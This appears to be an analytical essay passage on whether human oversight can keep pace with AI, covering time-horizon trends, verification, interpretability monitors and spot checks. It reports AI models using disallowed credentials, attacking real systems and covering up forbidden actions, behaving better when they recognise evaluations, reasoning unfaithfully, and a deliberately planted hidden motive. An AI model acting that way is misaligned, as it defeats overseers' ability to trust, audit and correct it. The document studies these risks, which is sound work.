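The rate seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain, because one plausible kind of error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3. Tenfold increases in the horizon also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to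 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

It is less clear whether the trend describes ordinary work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, which suggests a time horizon closer to three hours than to 27. Using a stricter standard of 80% success, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

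Models are also weaker at tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't find any of the designs useful. But it also reports that newer models are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. People who oversee such work probably have more time to learn, though perhaps not much more.

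Overseers only need to recognise whether the model's work is good, not match its ability. If checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, a reviewer can check a 27-hour task in under three hours. A year later, at METR's growth rate for task length, the model can do tasks of about 270 hours, and checking one takes 27 hours. A tenfold advantage therefore lasts about a year, unless the reviewer gets help or checks only part of the work.

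Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. In an early experiment, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people answered difficult questions while talking to an unreliable chatbot. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it. This shows that people can get useful help from a system they can't fully trust. It doesn't show whether they learned anything, because they had the chatbot's help when they were tested.

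### When checking is easier than producing

Much of the hope for human oversight depends on work being easier to check than to do. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, it is hard to find a request that makes a coding assistant insert malicious code, but once someone has found one, anybody can run it and look at the result.

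Mathematics has an especially strong version of this. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a proof so precisely that a simple program can check every step. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People can know that the proof is correct without following all of it. They still have to confirm that the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem, but this is far less work than checking the proof themselves.

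Checking gets harder when the claim is that something doesn't exist. To confirm by hand that 8,053 has no factors except itself and 1, someone would have to try dividing it by all 24 primes up to 89. A reviewer who approves a program as secure is similarly claiming that no attack on it will work. One successful attack would disprove that claim, but failing to find one is weak evidence unless the search was thorough. Omissions are also hard to detect, because nothing on the page marks where a missing contract clause should be.

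Some work cannot be checked quickly. A research plan may take years to succeed or fail, and a good plan can fail through bad luck. Judging a plan in advance takes much the same knowledge as writing one, and the reviewer may have to think of a better plan to see what is wrong with the one proposed.

An acceptable result also doesn't show how the model got it. An agent might finish a task with a password it wasn't supposed to use. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning didn't reflect what drove their actions. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers now worry more about this because capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A reviewer who relies on the written reasoning may therefore see less of what matters as models improve, however much the reviewer has learned.

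### Learning from superhuman game programs

Machines have played chess and Go better than people for years, and some players have learned from them. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples.

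Four leading grandmasters tried to solve puzzles that illustrated these patterns. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, without explanation in words. After that, they tried new puzzles based on the same patterns, and all four scored higher than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is impressive, since these players had little left to learn from other people. But the smallest gain was about one extra puzzle, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The final test came soon after the teaching, so it doesn't show how much the players retained. The researchers had also deliberately chosen ideas that a weaker player could learn, so the result shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but not how much.

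The evidence from Go covers far more players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed over 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman Go program to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the program's own choice. The quality of human moves changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these were better than earlier novel moves.

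The players may partly have memorised openings that the programs favoured. Their moves were also scored by a program of the kind they were studying, so copied moves would tend to score well. Since nobody assigned players to train with AI, other changes in professional Go could have contributed. Still, a clear rise in scores after more than sixty years of little change is hard to explain without the programs.

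These players got better without catching up, and no professional can now expect to beat a strong program in normal play. Oversight depends more on whether a weaker player can find a stronger program's mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to attack KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, although it wasn't good at ordinary Go. Human experts then learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. People can therefore learn a specific weakness in a system far stronger than they are, though in this case another program had to find it first.

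All of this learning relied on games having a clear winner. A grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move strange has good reason to study it, because AlphaZero wins. A lawyer who finds a model's clause strange can't tell as easily whether it is better than their own or just wrong. If they adopt it, they may learn something new or learn a mistake, and might never find out which. The rules of Go also stay the same, so a lesson from 2018 still applies, while lessons about one version of a coding agent may not apply to the next.

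The game results should apply best to work where somebody can verify the answer, such as code with thorough tests or proofs that a computer can check. Reviewers in those fields could study cases where the model was right and experts had expected it to be wrong. The results are a much weaker reason for optimism about contracts and research plans.

### Making a model's work easier to understand

Developers can try to make models' work easier to follow instead of waiting for people to catch up. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. Sometimes the larger model had to write a convincing wrong solution instead, and the smaller model learned to catch these. As training went on, people with limited time also judged the honest solutions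 more accurately.

When a model was trained heavily and only for correct answers, people made nearly twice as many errors judging its solutions as they did judging those of less optimised models. But a model trained to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. A company that wants understandable work may therefore have to accept weaker performance, at least with this method and the models of the time.

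People might learn from reading a clear solution, as they do from a worked example, but Kirchner and colleagues measured only how well people judged the solutions they were shown. Their method also rewards a larger model for solutions that a smaller model accepts, and this doesn't guarantee that the written steps are how the larger model reached its answer.

Another approach is to translate what happens inside the model into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to do this for activations, the lists of numbers a model computes while it processes text. One copy of the model describes an activation in writing, and another copy tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be worse.

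In one test, researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive, which made it behave oddly in dozens of ways. Auditors who could read the descriptions identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, even without access to the data that had instilled it, compared with less than 3% when they used other tools. The descriptions helped, but the auditors still failed in most attempts.

The descriptions can also be wrong. Some mention phrases that never appeared in the text the model was reading. Those errors are easy to catch, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries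 to confirm them with independent methods.

Lindsey describes a broader change at Anthropic, where the interpretability team once aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely but now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Tools that turn internal activity into text are becoming the basis of Anthropic's monitors for deployed models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains.

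This change makes sense if the aim is to catch bad behaviour soon, but it may do less for human understanding. Schut and colleagues also started from a model's internal activity, but they turned it into lessons that grandmasters could use without the computer. People who read a monitor's descriptions have to consult it again for each new case. The descriptions also come from a copy of the model under review, which may have the same blind spots.

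The auditors in Anthropic's test were AI agents, so the result doesn't show whether people learn from these descriptions. Researchers could test whether the tool gives human auditors lasting understanding or makes them dependent on it by measuring how it affects their skills, for instance by asking them to predict, without the tool, how a model will behave in new situations. Until someone does this, it seems safest to assume that these tools, like critique models and debate, extend what overseers can do only while they are using them.

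### Why a conference asks authors to explain their papers

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists are already dealing with work that its authors may not understand. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why people study them. It received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions, and the public list for 2027 shows 1,665.

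STOC allows authors and reviewers to use AI, but they must disclose it. Each author can appear on at most five submissions, and according to the STOC call for papers, every author must be human and take responsibility for the work. Authors must also submit a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the results, the main ideas of the proof and why the problem matters. They can use AI to help with the slides, but the speaker must be a visible human author, and the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers can reject a paper because of a poor talk alone, according to the STOC video instructions.

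In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) recalls that STOC has asked authors for videos since 2020, originally because of COVID, and describes spending half a week on a good one. For 2027, the committee also considers the video when judging a submission.

An author who has to explain a result for half an hour has a strong reason to study what an AI produced. Some will probably find gaps in their understanding while they prepare, just as a reviewer can by writing a full critique. But an author could also memorise an explanation the AI wrote. STOC is worried about speakers who can't answer basic questions, and a recorded talk includes no questions. A ten-minute live conversation would be a better test, because an author who had only memorised the explanation would struggle with a question such as "where does the proof fail if you drop this assumption?"

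Time is the obvious obstacle. Watching every video once, at an average of 25 minutes, would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 people on the programme committee. Live conversations would also need scheduling. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and the committee suggests using them when someone suspects that authors don't understand their AI-generated paper. That limits the time needed, but authors who can write a convincing paper with AI may not arouse suspicion.

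STOC calls its policies experiments and won't announce its decisions until February 2027, so nobody knows yet whether the rule works. The committee mainly wants speakers who can tell other researchers why a result matters and what to study next, rather than a way to catch wrong proofs. Even if computers eventually check every proof, people will need some understanding of mathematics to decide which theorems are worth proving.

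### What people should still do

Researchers and companies disagree about how to respond if human expertise can't keep up everywhere. Mitchell and colleagues want people to stay capable of expert oversight and think developers should treat overseers' needs as seriously as agents' abilities. Their best argument is that nobody can test an agent on every sequence of actions it might take, so someone has to be able to recognise a new kind of failure when it happens. People and models also tend to make different mistakes, which may be why Google DeepMind's fact-checkers did better than the AI rater on the cases where it was least confident.

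However, checking requires more expertise as the work gets longer and harder. The fact-checkers' advantage depended on which model they faced, and a later model might be better on those cases too. Employers also have less incentive to maintain human skill as their automated checkers improve. Expert checking seems realistic where mistakes do serious harm and the subject changes slowly, such as in medicine or nuclear power, but it is hard to see how people could stay expert enough to check everything coding agents produce.

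Another option is for people to choose the goals and make spot checks while AI does most of the checking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's own research, in which agents do a growing share of the work while people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. This division uses scarce human time where models are still weak. It also leaves people in charge of goals, and who should set those depends partly on who has the right to decide, however capable the models are.

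Spot checks can show that errors are uncommon without a review of every output. If an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, the employer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all outputs are faulty. This assumes the auditor notices every error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 2%. Random checks are poor at finding rare disasters. If one output in 10,000 contains sabotage, a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including a sabotaged output.

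People who choose goals also need to know the subject. A research director who has never run an experiment will struggle to tell a promising result from one that only looks impressive, and it is unclear how anyone would develop that judgment if agents ran all the experiments. This arrangement therefore still needs some people who do the work themselves, but fewer than expert checking does, so it is more plausible when AI produces large volumes of work.

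Some people expect human oversight to become unnecessary as researchers get better at alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Once a system is more accurate than its overseers and reliably well-behaved, their corrections will mostly add mistakes and delay. Few people check a calculator's arithmetic by hand. AI may also speed up alignment research itself. Anthropic had Claude work on benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, and Claude found fixes that improved results on all ten without making the models less capable.

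Knowing when a system has become that reliable is difficult. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so good test results may overstate how well they behave in use. The descriptions in Anthropic's research suggested that Claude identified 26% of the problems on a popular coding benchmark as an evaluation, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

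People came to trust calculators on a narrow task with answers that anyone could check. Some AI work is already like this, and a company could reasonably stop reviewing automatic spelling corrections, for example. Before it stopped reviewing an agent with access to a hospital's records, the company would need evidence from extended real-world use, and people who could tell whether that evidence was sound.
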